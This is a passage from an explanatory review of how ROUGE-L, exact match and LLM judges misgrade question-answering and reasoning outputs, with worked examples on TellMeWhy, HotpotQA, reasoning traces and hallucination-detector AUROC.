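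The studies also differ in design. Krishna and colleagues compared answers with shortened versions of the same answers, so only the length and the missing content changed. Xian and colleagues compared different answers, and the long ones may have differed from the short ones in other ways, such as which model wrote them. An evaluator can repeat Krishna and colleagues' experiment on a new benchmark to see whether longer answers raise or lower ROUGE-L scores there.

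### How much can correct answers vary?

ASQA also has paragraph-length answers, but there ROUGE-L scores a trivial baseline well below real answers. Its questions have several correct answers, depending on how one reads them. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two because a revolution changed the ruler that year. Stelmakh and colleagues gave trained annotators the possible readings, the short answer to each and relevant Wikipedia passages, and asked them to combine these into one explanation. Two annotators' answers to the same question had an average ROUGE-L of 49.6, about three times the figure for ELI5. Repeating the question eight times scored 15.3, compared with 43.0 for the best ordinary system and 49.4 for people.

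Stelmakh and colleagues also compared six sets of ASQA answers, four from systems and two from people, and found a correlation of 0.82 between average ROUGE-L and people's overall preference. This is high, but it rests on six points, and people preferred the two human sets to the others by a wide margin.

Xian and colleagues instead tested whether ROUGE-L could rank individual answers. Annotators rated answers from seven models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, for correctness and informativeness. The table gives the Spearman correlations between ROUGE-L and those ratings.

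| Benchmark | Answers rated | Reported average | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 343 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.53 |
| ANTIQUE | 1,386 | −0.08 | −0.14 to 0.29 |
| WikiEval | 350 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.75 |

The seven models' correlations on ANTIQUE average about 0.06, which differs from the reported average. By either figure, ROUGE-L was almost useless for ranking individual ANTIQUE answers.

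The ASQA correlations of 0.82 and 0.11 are compatible, because averaging over many questions removes much of the noise in individual scores, and Stelmakh and colleagues' six sets differed widely in quality. Still, other methods predicted the individual ratings much better. On the same ASQA answers, GPT-4 with detailed instructions reached a correlation of 0.55, and counting how many of the required short answers appeared in the paragraph reached 0.41. For questions like these, checking for specific facts is much more informative than measuring the whole paragraph's overlap with a gold answer.

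Xian and colleagues attribute the gap between ANTIQUE and WikiEval to the type of question. WikiEval asks for facts from Wikipedia pages, which limits what a correct answer can contain. ROUGE-L had a slightly higher average correlation there than GPT-4 did (0.56 against 0.49 to 0.51). ANTIQUE's questions come from Yahoo! Answers, and about three-quarters start with "how" or "why". Hashemi and Zamani showed the crowdworkers who judged replies the answer that the original asker had chosen, but called it only a "possibly correct answer". Their instructions explained that a reply could differ from it and still be correct, which ROUGE-L cannot take into account.

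### Low overlap with 99% similarity

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared ROUGE-L with measures of meaning on 11,515 questions posted to Reddit in September 2025. Llama 3.1 8B summarised the replies to each question, and the summary served as the reference. Four models, including Llama itself, then answered each question in under 50 words.

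One measure was cosine similarity, which compares vectors representing two texts and is 100% when the vectors point in the same direction. The other was natural language inference, which uses a classifier to label whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). All figures are percentages.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity | Follows from the reference | Contradicts it | Neutral |
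|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.9 | 99.2 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.7 | 99.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 99.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 90.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2 | 99.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 87.0 |

In Krishnappa and colleagues' inference results, at most 9% of answers followed from the reference. A faithful paraphrase should follow from the original, so this counts against their conclusion that the models preserved the references' meaning while changing nearly all the words. Gemma had the lowest ROUGE-L but the highest share of answers that followed from the reference.

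One of their examples shows why 99% similarity is weak evidence of shared meaning. The question asks for the strangest unsolved mystery, and the reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. Gemma answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which is reasonable but doesn't paraphrase anything in the reference. Its answer had a cosine similarity of 99.5% to the reference and a ROUGE-L of 7.9. Interpreting that similarity requires the control Krishna and colleagues used for ROUGE-L, which is to score an answer to an unrelated question. If unrelated answers also score close to 99%, cosine similarity can't distinguish good answers from irrelevant ones.

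The low ROUGE-L scores are also hard to interpret, because the references summarize a discussion while the models answer a question. One question was whether people shower in the morning or at night. According to the reference, preferences varied, and Mistral replied that either is fine and it's a matter of personal preference. The reply scored 30.7, more than twice Mistral's average, although it doesn't choose a time. A direct answer such as "At night, because I sleep better" would share few words with the reference. People did not rate the models' answers, so the study can't show how many were good.

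### How reliable are human ratings of long answers?

People also struggle to judge answers of this length. Krishna and colleagues' raters were volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, who were often unfamiliar with the topics. They spent an average of two minutes on each pair and found judging especially hard when only part of an answer was correct. They preferred the human answers 68% to 14%, which is too large a gap to dismiss as noise, but it is better evidence about relevance than about factual accuracy.

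Xu and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers, which took them 15 to 30 minutes per question. Where more than one expert rated a pair, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The experts often disagreed because they valued different qualities. They mentioned factual accuracy more often than the crowdworkers in an earlier study did, and were less likely to base their choice on brevity.

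Disagreement between experts does not fully explain ROUGE's poor results. Xu and colleagues estimate that two experts agreed on the better answer 80% of the time. ROUGE agreed with the experts 58% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer agreed with them 68% of the time.

The experts also cast doubt on the gold answers. When they compared answers from a 2022 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with highly upvoted Reddit answers, they preferred the model's 61.8% of the time. The share was 90% in economics and law but only 24.4% in history, where the human answers were much longer. Krishna and colleagues could treat human answers as a ceiling because people clearly preferred those answers to their system's. With stronger models, evaluators need to check that people still prefer the human answers before treating them as a ceiling.

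Newer systems write whole reports, which take even longer to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank three research reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, or 82.9% when ties were treated more leniently. Some experts preferred the reports they found more relevant and complete, while others gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Agreement was higher when the systems differed clearly in quality, so human ratings are least dependable for choosing between systems of similar quality.

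## When do these scores hide a failure of reasoning?

On ELI5, a system kept nearly all of its ROUGE-L score when Krishna and colleagues gave it random documents, so the score was no evidence that it used what it retrieved. Scores on reasoning benchmarks have the same weakness, because a system can match the text of a gold answer without making the inference the question is meant to test. It may copy a sentence from the story, do well only on the easy questions that make up most of the benchmark, or reach the right final answer through invalid steps.

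### Copying the story instead of explaining it

Lal and colleagues designed the TellMeWhy benchmark to test whether systems can infer reasons that a story leaves out. Its stories are five sentences long and describe everyday events. A program used templates to turn sentences from the stories into questions, so "Cam ordered a pizza and took it home" became "Why did Cam order a pizza?" Three crowdworkers answered each question and noted whether the story stated the answer. For 28.82% of the questions, at least two of the three said it did not. The researchers call these implicit-answer questions. The pizza question is one of them, because the story never mentions that Cam was hungry.

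A system can answer some why-questions by repeating the sentence before the action. In one story, the sentence "He looked for his pizza cutter but did not find it" comes just before Cam picks up the knife, and it explains why he uses the knife. This does not work for the first action in a story, because nothing comes before it, and 55.03% of questions about first actions are implicit-answer questions. If the system instead repeats the first sentence, "Cam ordered a pizza and took it home", it gives no reason for the action. But that answer shares the word "Cam" with the gold answer "Cam was hungry", so its ROUGE-L is 2 · 1/(8 + 3) = 0.18. The correct reply "He wanted something to eat" shares no words with the gold answer and gets 0.

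Lal and colleagues tested language models of the time, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on the benchmark's own examples. They counted an answer as copied if more than 90% of its words also occurred in the story.

| Answers from | Copied answers | Average overlap with the story | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, as released | 5.50% | 53.71% | 0.13 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 59.44% | 85.91% | 0.24 |
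| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 27.44% | 76.51% | 0.25 |
| People | 35.03% | 57.04% | – |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled T5's ROUGE-L score and raised its share of copied answers more than tenfold. But UnifiedQA scored slightly higher while copying less than half as often, so a system's ROUGE-L score doesn't indicate how much it copied.

Copying isn't necessarily a mistake. People's answers met the definition of copying 35% of the time, even though the instructions told them not to copy, and the story contains a reason for about 71% of the questions. Human ratings are needed to tell whether the copied words explain anything. Raters found the fine-tuned models' answers mostly grammatical but often not valid as reasons. In a follow-up, *Using Commonsense Knowledge to Answer Why-Questions*, Lal, Tandon and colleagues reported that the original T5 system's answers averaged 0.36 for validity on a scale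 from −2 to 2, and −0.27 on implicit-answer questions. Human answers averaged 1.35 and 1.28. A version of T5 whose input separated the question from the story more clearly did better, but raters still accepted only 61% of its answers, and 42% on implicit-answer questions, compared with 99% and 97% for people.

In one of the follow-up's examples, a larger model, GPT-3, was given a story about a couple who announce a pregnancy by writing it on a cake. Asked why they wrote it, GPT-3 replied "They wrote it on a cake", which is a sentence from the story. The reply is fluent and true but doesn't give a reason, and it got a neutral rating of 0. When the researchers added statements of everyday knowledge to the prompt, GPT-3 replied "To let their friends know that they were expecting a baby", and the rating rose to 2.

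### How easy questions hold up an average

The two best models in the 2021 study had ROUGE-L scores of 0.24 and 0.25 on the whole test set, but only 0.17 and 0.18 on implicit-answer questions. The overall score looks better because most of the questions are easier. If *p* is the share of implicit-answer questions, *I* the average score on them and *E* the average on the rest, then

overall score = *p* · *I* + (1 − *p*) · *E*

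If the test set has the same share of implicit-answer questions as the full collection (28.82%), T5's overall score of 0.24 implies a score of about 0.27 on the other questions. With no change to the model, T5 would then get 0.26 on a benchmark with 10% implicit-answer questions, 0.22 on one with 50%, and about 0.21 on one that asked only about first actions.

A new system can also raise the average without getting better at inference. If it scored 0.31 instead of 0.27 on the questions with stated reasons and stayed at 0.17 on those without, its overall score would rise from 0.24 to 0.27. A reader who saw only the overall score could mistake the gain for progress on the questions without stated reasons, which set TellMeWhy apart from earlier benchmarks.

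Accuracy scores on commonsense benchmarks can also hide failures of reasoning. Lian, Sun and colleagues found in *Beyond Surface Simplicity* that accuracy differed by up to 24.8% between difficulty levels within a single benchmark. The levels depended on how much reasoning a question required beyond knowing the facts, and the benchmarks don't record this.

The drop in ROUGE-L on implicit-answer questions does not by itself prove that the models reasoned badly. When a story doesn't state the reason, people have to answer in their own words, so a valid answer from a model is probably less likely to match their wording. Lal and colleagues found that the models' ROUGE scores were higher when a larger share of the words in the human answers came from the story. The validity ratings are better evidence of a reasoning failure, because raters could accept a good reason however it was worded.

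### Right answers after invalid steps

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. An evaluator who extracts the final answer and applies exact match ignores the trace, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer reached by sound reasoning.

*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measures how often small language models reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. The traces came from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions from four commonsense reasoning benchmarks. Three of the researchers read 2,421 traces and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. They agreed closely on a shared sample of 100 (Fleiss' kappa 0.84). The share of right answers with flawed reasoning ranged from 14.7% to 24.0% across the benchmarks and averaged 17.9%. These figures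 are only a rough guide, because the paper describes them in one place as shares of all responses and in another as shares of the flawed traces. The highest figure was for StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions give a guess an even chance of being right.

In 42 to 63% of all traces with flawed reasoning, including those with wrong answers, the first error was a false or unverifiable fact. For example, one model stated that leaves are the main source of nectar for honey. The first error in another 28 to 35% was an invalid inference. In the paper's example, a model correctly states that salt lowers the freezing point of water, then concludes that salt makes it easier for ice to form. The remaining traces began to go wrong when the model misread the question or the options.

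Models can easily get lucky on multiple-choice questions, but lucky answers also occur in mathematics, where the model has to produce the answer itself. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check each step of solutions whose final answers were correct. The annotators rejected solutions that skipped essential steps, misapplied rules, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer. In one rejected solution, the model assumed without justification that *f*(0) = 1, *f*(1) = 1 and *f*(1/2) = −1, and still got the right answer.

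Such solutions were more common on harder problems, and general-purpose models produced more of them than models trained for mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a higher rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. A skipped step makes a written solution inadequate, but it is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a false step, because the model may have done the step correctly without writing it down.

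Scores are more likely to hide a failure of reasoning when a model gets many attempts. A common score, pass@*N*, counts a problem as solved if any of *N* attempts ends in the right answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but reaches the right answer by luck in 1% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts ends in the right answer is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Wang and colleagues found that pass@*N* was more prone to such false successes than picking one solution with a scoring model. They did not test models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, which have since become standard.

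#### Where do the right answers come from?

Some correct answers that follow faulty reasoning may come from memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the name "Miracle Step" for a jump to the right answer from reasoning that doesn't lead there. In one experiment, the researchers made models give only a final answer, without steps, and collected the most probable candidates. For problems whose earlier solutions had contained a Miracle Step, the candidates included the right answer 83% of the time. Guessing can explain part of this when few answers are possible, but the researchers conclude that models had probably memorised many of the answers during training.

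Even on counting tasks, models can give right answers that their traces don't support. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 80 correct counts of sequences longer than the models could normally handle. In 30 of them, the trace contained no actual counting.

A trace may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned two models with under 2 billion parameters and compared their answers with their traces. It reports right answers with wrong traces in 25.7% of cases on the CoTemp benchmark, 32.7% on MARCO and 71.54% on bAbI. On MARCO, the answer and the trace were both right in only 2.5% of cases, so about 93% of the right answers came with a wrong trace. Models trained on right answers deliberately paired with wrong traces still answered well. So a wrong trace shows that the model's explanation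 is unreliable, but not necessarily that its answer was a guess.

#### Why the reported rates differ so much

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher rates than Molfese and colleagues. It analysed 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and judged the reasoning flawed in 50 to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. A trace counted as flawed if its reasoning-quality score was below 0.8, so the rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest rate, although it was otherwise relatively strong. The paper suggests that it may have written longer traces, which have more room for mistakes.

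Many of those mistakes may be harmless. A model can make an error, abandon that approach and then solve the problem correctly. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used language models to map which steps in a trace served as premises for later ones. For most of the models trained to reason at length, errors seldom fed into the final answer. So counting the correct answers with an error somewhere in the trace can greatly overstate how many depend on one.

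Automatic checks can also miss errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, used one check for arithmetic and a judge to look for missing intermediate results. Together they caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer.

Comparing two models under the same procedure avoids some of these difficulties, because the same definition of an error applies to both. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model with 8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions from another model. Accuracy on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, hardly changed. The share of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, which exact match on the final number would not have shown. The judge was unsure about some steps, but the increase was still 3.1 percentage points if all of those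 were correct, and 15.9 if all were wrong.

### Questions that have a shortcut

Systems can sometimes answer multi-hop questions without combining facts from several places, which these questions are meant to require. For example, "Which river flows through the city where the composer of *The Magic Flute* died?" is meant to lead from the opera to Mozart, then to Vienna, then to the Danube. But if the supplied passages mention only one river, a system can answer "the Danube" just by looking for a river, and exact match gives it full marks.

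Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, showed that many questions in HotpotQA, a widely used multi-hop benchmark, can be answered without multi-hop reasoning. Their single-hop model reached a token F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop models of the time. People who were not shown all the paragraphs needed for the intended reasoning could still answer over 80% of the questions. A single hop can be enough when a question asks for a specific type of thing, such as a river, that appears only once, or when it includes more clues than a reader needs.

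An F1 of 67 isn't evidence of multi-hop reasoning, because the systems used a shortcut. The shortcut was legitimate, since the answers were correct and people could use it too. ROPES has a related weakness, in that its questions usually offer two options, so a guess is often right.

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) tested for this by changing the supplied text so that a single hop no longer led to the answer. In the opera example, an evaluator could add a passage about Salzburg and its river, the Salzach. A system that only looks for a river would have two candidates, while one that follows the whole chain would still answer "the Danube". In the paper, a single-hop model did much worse with the altered text than with the original.

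### Sound answers with low scores

Low scores aren't reliable evidence of bad reasoning either. In the follow-up to TellMeWhy, Lal and colleagues compared models of different sizes, with and without added statements of everyday knowledge. The validity figures are the percentages of answers that raters accepted on a separate set of 464 questions.

| Model | ROUGE-L, all | ROUGE-L, implicit | Valid, all | Valid, implicit |
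|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.24 | 0.17 | 61 | 42 |
| T5-11B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-3 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 83 | 80 |
| GPT-3 with added knowledge | 0.24 | 0.21 | 87 | 85 |

GPT-3 without added knowledge had the lowest ROUGE-L, but raters accepted nearly twice as many of its answers to implicit-answer questions as T5-base's. The researchers had fine-tuned both T5 models, but not GPT-3, on the benchmark's human answers, so the T5 models had learned how such answers usually look. GPT-3's low score therefore reflects its wording more than its understanding of the stories.

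One question was why a couple called Matt and Sarah were pregnant. GPT-3's answer, "Matt and Sarah were pregnant because they wanted to have a baby", got the top rating of 2. The human answer, "The two had previously been intimate together", got 1. The answers share no words, so GPT-3's ROUGE-L against the human answer is 0.

Reporting ROUGE-L for the hard questions alone doesn't solve this. T5-base and T5-11B both scored 0.17 on implicit-answer questions, although raters accepted 42% of one model's answers and 75% of the other's. When GPT-3 received the added knowledge, its overall ROUGE-L rose by more than half, but its share of valid answers rose by only four percentage points. ROUGE-L can therefore greatly exaggerate a difference in reasoning or fail to show it at all.

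Exact match can mark correct final answers wrong even when the answer is a number. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* reports that a strict extraction program rejected many of the original model's correct answers because the number was in bold type. The paper replaced it with a program that accepted the formats of both the original and fine-tuned models. With the strict program, fine-tuning would probably have appeared to improve accuracy when it had mainly changed the formatting.

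### Tests that separate reasoning from matching

#### Paired questions

An evaluator can change the fact that decides an answer and ask again to check whether a system responds to that fact. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives a pair of questions from HotpotQA. One asks which plant genus has more species, Marsilea or Brabejum, and the other asks which has fewer. The right answers are "Marsilea" and "Brabejum". A system that has merely learned to associate "Marsilea" with such questions gets one of them right.

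Researchers call a group of minimally different questions like this a contrast set. Consistency is the share of groups in which the system answers every question correctly. Always answering "Marsilea" gives 50% accuracy on the pair but 0% consistency. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50% and an expected consistency of 25%.

Consistency, the share of pairs with both answers right, should be interpreted alongside accuracy, which limits the values it can take. Suppose a system answers 100 pairs of questions with 80% accuracy, making 40 mistakes in 200 answers. If the mistakes come two to a pair, they affect 20 pairs and consistency is 80%. If each falls in a different pair, they affect 40 pairs and consistency is 60%. If they are scattered at random, consistency is about 0.8², or 64%. In general, a system with accuracy *a* on pairs has a consistency between 2*a* − 1 (or 0, if that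 is negative) and *a*. The paper therefore recommends comparing a model's consistency with the range possible at its accuracy. For example, a seemingly low consistency of 62% is about what randomly scattered mistakes would produce at an accuracy of 80%.

Pairs work well with exact match when the answers are names, as with the two plants. When the answers are sentences, ROUGE-L can give a wrong answer a passing score. Suppose an evaluator changes the pizza story so that Cam finds the cutter but it is broken, and the new gold answer is "his pizza cutter was broken". A system that gives the same answer to both versions, "he could not find his pizza cutter", matches the original gold answer exactly and scores 2 · 3/(7 + 5) = 0.5 against the new one. At a threshold of 0.3, it is marked correct on both questions. Pairs with free-form answers need a scorer that can tell the two answers apart, such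 as a human rater.

In some paired tests, one question in each pair is impossible to answer. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems and made a flawed copy of each by changing a given value or an assumption (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*). Models had to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning that a problem might be flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, or 13%. A test with only the valid problems would not have revealed these failures.

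Testing only the flawed problems would also mislead, because a model could pass by rejecting every problem. Yang and Wang therefore scored the valid and flawed problems separately. They later retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three of the four solved fewer of the valid ones. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a greater tendency to call any problem flawed.

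#### Checking the steps

An evaluator can ask about each step of a multi-hop question separately. *MuSiQue* (2021) makes this possible by building its questions out of simpler ones and keeping the simple questions, their answers and the paragraphs that support them. It joins two questions if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions. For example, "Who composed *The Magic Flute*?" and "Where did Mozart die?" combine into a question that asks where the composer of *The Magic Flute* died.

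If a system answers "Vienna" to the combined question but names the wrong composer when asked separately, it probably didn't follow the intended reasoning steps. If it gets every simple question right and the combined one wrong, it has the facts but failed to combine them. Getting everything right is good evidence that it followed the intended steps, but not proof, since a system may know each fact and still use a shortcut on the combined question.

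*TRACE*, by Imani, Moon and colleagues, applies a similar idea to models that solve mathematical and scientific problems with images. It breaks each problem into short sub-questions with known answers and checks whether the model's answers are consistent. This exposed mistakes that scoring the final answer had missed. Exact match may be adequate for the sub-answers because they are short, as long as the program recognises different ways of writing the same value.

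#### Reporting subsets

Subset scores require labels for the kind of reasoning each question needs, which TellMeWhy already has. Its dataset card on Hugging Face lists the individual annotators' judgments on whether the story states the answer, so anyone can separately score the questions whose answers are implicit. It also flags the questions meant for human rating, and the benchmark's creators recommend human rating as the correct way to track progress.

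A subset average can still hide failures that finer labels reveal. In their follow-up, Lal and colleagues sorted the implicit-answer questions by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. Added knowledge raised T5-11B's share of valid answers across the whole subset from 75% to 77%. But the share fell on questions about why someone reacted to an event, and these made up 25.4% of the subset.

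## Can the choice of metric change which system or method looks best?

A metric can misjudge many answers and still rank systems correctly, as long as it misjudges every system's answers at the same rates. Suppose a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and the metric accepts a share *r* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. The system's score is then

score = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *w*

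Suppose a metric accepts a fraction *r* of a system's correct answers and a fraction *w* of its wrong ones. If *r* and *w* are the same for all systems and *r* is larger than *w*, the most accurate system gets the highest score. With *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 0, for example, every score is half the system's true accuracy, but the order is right. The order can change only when *r* or *w* differs between systems, perhaps because one system answers in a word and another in a sentence.

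### Five systems on two benchmarks

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared string matching with human judgment for five systems from early 2023, all long outdated. FiD retrieves passages and gives a short answer. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 answered from memory, and Bing Chat searched the web. The researchers judged the answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They scored FiD's answers by exact match and the others, which were too long for that, by containment match. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted, with ranks in brackets.

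| System | Natural Questions, people | Natural Questions, string matching | TriviaQA, people | TriviaQA, string matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 (1) | 65.4 (1) | 89.6 (2) | 81.6 (2) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 (2) | 61.8 (2) | 90.2 (1) | 82.1 (1) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 (3) | 57.9 (4) | 84.5 (3) | 76.7 (3) |
| FiD | 68.9 (4) | 59.2 (3) | 81.5 (4) | 73.5 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 (5) | 50.7 (5) | 78.4 (5) | 71.0 (5) |

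String matching reversed people's ranking of only one pair of systems, FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA it ranked the systems in the same order as people did, although the paper states that no automatic method did this.

The benchmarks differ because of how many of each system's right answers string matching accepted. These acceptance rates can be calculated from the scores and the paper's figures for how often string matching agreed with people. On Natural Questions, string matching accepted 85% of FiD's right answers but only 76% of ChatGPT-3.5's, which turned ChatGPT-3.5's lead of 4.1 points into a deficit of 1.3. It also accepted about 9% of ChatGPT-3.5's wrong answers, which kept the deficit from being larger. On TriviaQA, string matching accepted 90 or 91% of the right answers from every system, so all five scores fell by similar amounts.

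The paper also prints a second set of human scores, under which string matching would reverse the ranking within three pairs of systems on Natural Questions. Those scores can't be right, because they put FiD's human score 10.5 points above its string-matching score, but the two methods disagreed on only 10.3% of its answers.

Containment match reversed only one of ten pairs, which is much better than exact match did in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, where it reversed about 25 of 66. This is probably mainly because containment match doesn't penalise chat models for answering in sentences.

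Replacing string matching with a language model made the ranking worse. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 as a judge, and on Natural Questions it ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last, reversing six of the ten system pairs. BERTScore produced the same order. The researchers suggest that Bing Chat's extra information and unusual formatting led the judge to misgrade its answers. Current judges are far stronger, but a judge can still distort a ranking if it makes more mistakes on one system's style than on another's.

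The choice of metric can also change how newer models rank. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher ROUGE-L accuracy than Mistral 7B in all six combinations of benchmark and prompt. Mistral scored higher with the LLM judge in four of the six, though by only 0.3 points in two of those four.

A small detail of the scoring program can also move a system several places in a ranking. *Don't Pick a Winner* compared methods for answering questions when the supplied facts may be wrong. Its simplest baseline called the model once and asked for possible answers, most likely first, separated by a vertical bar. The scoring program kept only the first item. Llama often wrote the subject of the question first and the requested value second, as in "Piqray | 300 MG", so the program discarded the actual answer. The baseline scored 14.0 under this rule and 27.5 when the program read the whole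 answer. Going by the paper's final table, 27.5 is the best score among the 11 competing methods, while 14.0 would have been eighth.

### How researchers test hallucination detectors

Researchers also use ROUGE-L to label answers right or wrong when they test other methods, such as hallucination detectors. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score without using the gold answer, for example by measuring how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Researchers then check whether the answers labeled wrong get higher suspicion scores, so mistakes in the labels affect which detector looks best.

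The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Suppose a detector gives three right answers suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Now suppose ROUGE-L mislabels the right answer that scored 0.6 as wrong. The answers labelled right now have scores of 0.1 and 0.3, those labelled wrong have 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and AUROC rises to 1. The detector looks perfect because ROUGE-L happened to mislabel the one right answer that the detector had scored above a wrong one.

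AUROC needs no cut-off for the detector's scores, but it needs a label for every answer, so researchers who use ROUGE-L to label answers must still choose a ROUGE-L threshold.

### ROUGE-L labels compared with human labels

*The Illusion of Progress* compares labels from ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, with the labels three volunteers gave to 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. In the table, precision is the share of answers a method labelled wrong that people also labelled wrong. Recall is the share of answers people labelled wrong that the method also labelled wrong.

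| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Only one set of counts fits these figures. People labelled 70 answers wrong and 130 right. ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 right ones, while the judge rejected 24. The table and the paper's abstract both show that ROUGE has low precision and misses few hallucinations, although one passage in the paper says the reverse.

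The researchers chose these 200 answers to include many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, which makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers. Both methods flagged at least 64 of the same 70 wrong answers, so the sample must also include cases where they agreed, although an appendix suggests it doesn't. On all of Mistral's answers to the prompt without examples, ROUGE-L's precision against the judge averaged 0.629 over three benchmarks.

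### Which detector looks best?

The researchers then tested six detectors twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L and once with labels from the judge. Three of the detectors need some explanation:

- Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the words of its answer, averaged over the answer's length.
- Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
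- eRank measures how varied the model's internal representations are while it produces the answer.

The table gives AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with no examples in the prompt. The last row uses answer length as the suspicion score.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
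| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth of the six detectors with ROUGE-L labels and first with judge labels, while perplexity falls from third to fifth. Perplexity's score drops from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the fall is 31%. Since guessing already scores 0.5, it may be more informative that perplexity's advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

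The researchers adapted eRank into a new hallucination detector, and it looked promising when they evaluated it with ROUGE. When they used judge labels instead, it did not predict errors consistently. They present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

Llama's results changed less. Averaged over the three benchmarks, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with judge labels than with ROUGE-L labels. But eRank dropped from first to fourth, and its average fell from 0.765 to 0.638. When the prompt included five short sample answers, eRank fell by only 0.029, probably because Llama's answers then looked more like the gold answers and ROUGE-L mislabelled fewer of them.

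#### Answer length as a detector

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone beat all six detectors on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. ROUGE-L marks most long answers wrong when the gold answers are short, so a detector that flags long answers predicts those labels well. Eigenscore and eRank correlated strongly with length, at 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the model, so part of their apparent success probably comes from tracking length.

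Perplexity is more puzzling. For Mistral, its correlation with length was −0.42, so longer answers tended to get lower suspicion scores. With labels that mark long answers wrong, perplexity should have an AUROC below 0.5, but its reported AUROC was 0.852. The paper reports no AUROC below 0.5 for any method, even though several are close to it. The researchers may have reversed a detector's scores whenever that gave a better result. Someone using the detector on new answers would need labels to know which direction was correct.

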